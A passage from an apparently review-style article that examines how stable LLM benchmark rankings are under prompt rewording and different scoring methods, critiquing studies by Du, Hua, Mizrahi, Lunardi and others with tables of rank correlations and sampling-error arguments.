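Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran the kind of control that Brittlebench lacks, although they ranked prompts instead of models. They gave three open models 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU and used greedy decoding. Each ranking used 50, 100 or 200 questions, the same for all 20 prompts, and they repeated it with five different draws of questions. The prompts stayed the same, so any change in their order came from the questions. With 200 questions, the results were:

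| Model | Test | Average rank correlation between draws | Different winners in five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

With 50 questions, the correlations were lower, between 0.28 and 0.76. Most of Brittlebench's correlations, 0.80 to 0.97, are no lower than those between draws of 200 questions. This comparison is rough, because 20 prompts for one model usually score closer together than six different models do.

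First place was less stable than the order as a whole. On MMLU, every draw of 200 questions gave Mistral-7B a different best prompt. Du and colleagues found the bad prompts easy to identify, and most changes occurred among prompts with similar averages. They also write that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their results show this only for Qwen2.5-7B.

One proposed method selects prompts by their average score minus a penalty for variation between draws. On a held-out draw, it did better than selecting by the average alone in 6 of 18 comparisons, worse in 4 and the same in 8. These results, from only five draws, don't show a clear improvement.

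### Four models under two scoring methods

A ranking can also change because the scoring fails for some models and prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each of twelve templates and averaged Spearman's correlation between the rankings over all 66 pairs of templates. On ARC-Challenge, the average for four open models was 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 when a judge model scored the written replies.

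| Test | Log-likelihood, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A rank correlation over four models is very coarse. Without ties, it can take only eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The averages in the table look more precise only because they combine many pairs of templates.

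Even so, the rise from 0.30 to 0.92 is too large to come from a few swaps between similar models. With log-likelihood scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of the four models. Eight templates used letters and four used numbers, so 32 of the 66 template pairs mix the two. If templates with the same kind of label agreed perfectly, an average correlation of −0.44 in the mixed pairs would produce the published 0.30. That would fit a scoring method that fails with one kind of label, and fails more for some models than for others.

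The remaining instability on ARC-Challenge could come from just two models. Llama-3.1 and Ministral average 82.6% and 83.5% with the judge, while Qwen2 and Gemma-2 are clearly ahead at 85.9% and 90.3%. If Llama-3.1 and Ministral swapped places in three of the twelve templates and nothing else changed, the average correlation would be 0.918, compared with the published 0.919. Given how much their scores vary between templates, a 0.9-point gap should reverse in about three of the twelve.

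The judge stabilised the order much less on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50. With 198 questions, a single score near 30% has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the test may be too small to separate these models. Adding the three hosted models raises the correlation to 0.90, but this doesn't show that the order of the open models is more stable, because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.2 in a ranking of four and by only 0.036 in a ranking of seven. If the hosted models always took the top three places in the same order, the changes that gave 0.50 among the four open models would give 0.91 among all seven.

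### The earlier evidence from paraphrased instructions

A major source of the claim that rewording changes rankings is a study by Mizrahi and colleagues. They ranked 16 models on ten simple language tasks from LMENTRY, using an average of about 240 paraphrased instructions per task, and 11 models on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard, using an average of about 175. Kendall's W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the BIG-bench Hard tasks. With this many paraphrases, W almost equals the average correlation between the rankings that two paraphrases produce.

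Their most striking examples come from searching many pairs of paraphrases. On one task, T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another, but the researchers chose this pair of instructions because its two rankings agreed least among the 15,225 possible pairs of 175 paraphrases. Their finding that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases with mostly opposite rankings also comes from searching many pairs.

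The tests were also small. Each instruction was to be scored on 100 questions. With that many, the difference between two models has a standard error of 5 points if they disagree on a quarter of the questions. In one LMENTRY task, the model has to give a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Every accuracy in the paper's examples from this task is a multiple of 1/26, so it seems to have had only 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet. It also had the lowest W of all, 0.27.

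Some effects are still too large to dismiss. Changing "contain" to "have" cut Falcon-7B's accuracy on the 26 letters from 81% to 19%, a net loss of 16 correct answers. The same edit raised Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy from 62% to 88%, a net gain of seven. A sign test on that gain gives a p-value of 0.016 at best, without correcting for the example having been chosen from many.

Mizrahi and colleagues also report that scores differed significantly between instructions on 21 of 25 tasks by Friedman's test. This test detects instructions that raise or lower most models' scores together, which need not change how the models rank. Scoring may also have contributed to these differences, since the researchers used exact string matching for BIG-bench and suspected an error in LMENTRY's own scoring script on one task.

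One of their results gives good reason to expect different rankings for different purposes. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with 74% accuracy when each model was judged by its best instruction. Averaged over all instructions, they scored only 17% and 15%. Picking the best of 240 instructions on 100 questions might add about 14 points by luck, far less than the gaps of 57 and 59 points here. A developer who can test instructions and keep the best one would rank these models much higher than a developer whose users write their own.

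### Distant models and near-equals

Models that are far apart in accuracy mostly keep their order. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each paraphrased five times by GPT-4o mini. Accuracy fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the rankings stayed relatively stable. The models always gave their most probable token as the answer, so run-to-run noise should have been small.

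Rankings in this group were easy to keep stable because average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%. Four models in the upper half all averaged 75%, and six at the bottom scored almost identically on every test, close to guessing. A high correlation across all 34 models mainly shows that paraphrasing does not move a model from one end of the list to the other. Lunardi and colleagues provide good evidence that rewording does not make rankings arbitrary, but not that the four models at 75% rarely swap places.

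*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for uses in German public administration, ranks 15 models under three prompts that differ in how specific they are as well as in wording. The average rank correlation between prompts for the overall score (Kendall's τ) was 0.683, so two prompts disagreed on average about the order of roughly 17 of the 105 pairs of models. Some models moved by up to seven places, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart under all three prompts, and nearly all the changes in order were in the middle.

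A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. If the 15 models were evenly spaced over that range, neighbours would be 0.017 apart. An ordinary change of prompt is therefore enough to move a model past two of its neighbours, but not from the bottom group to the top.
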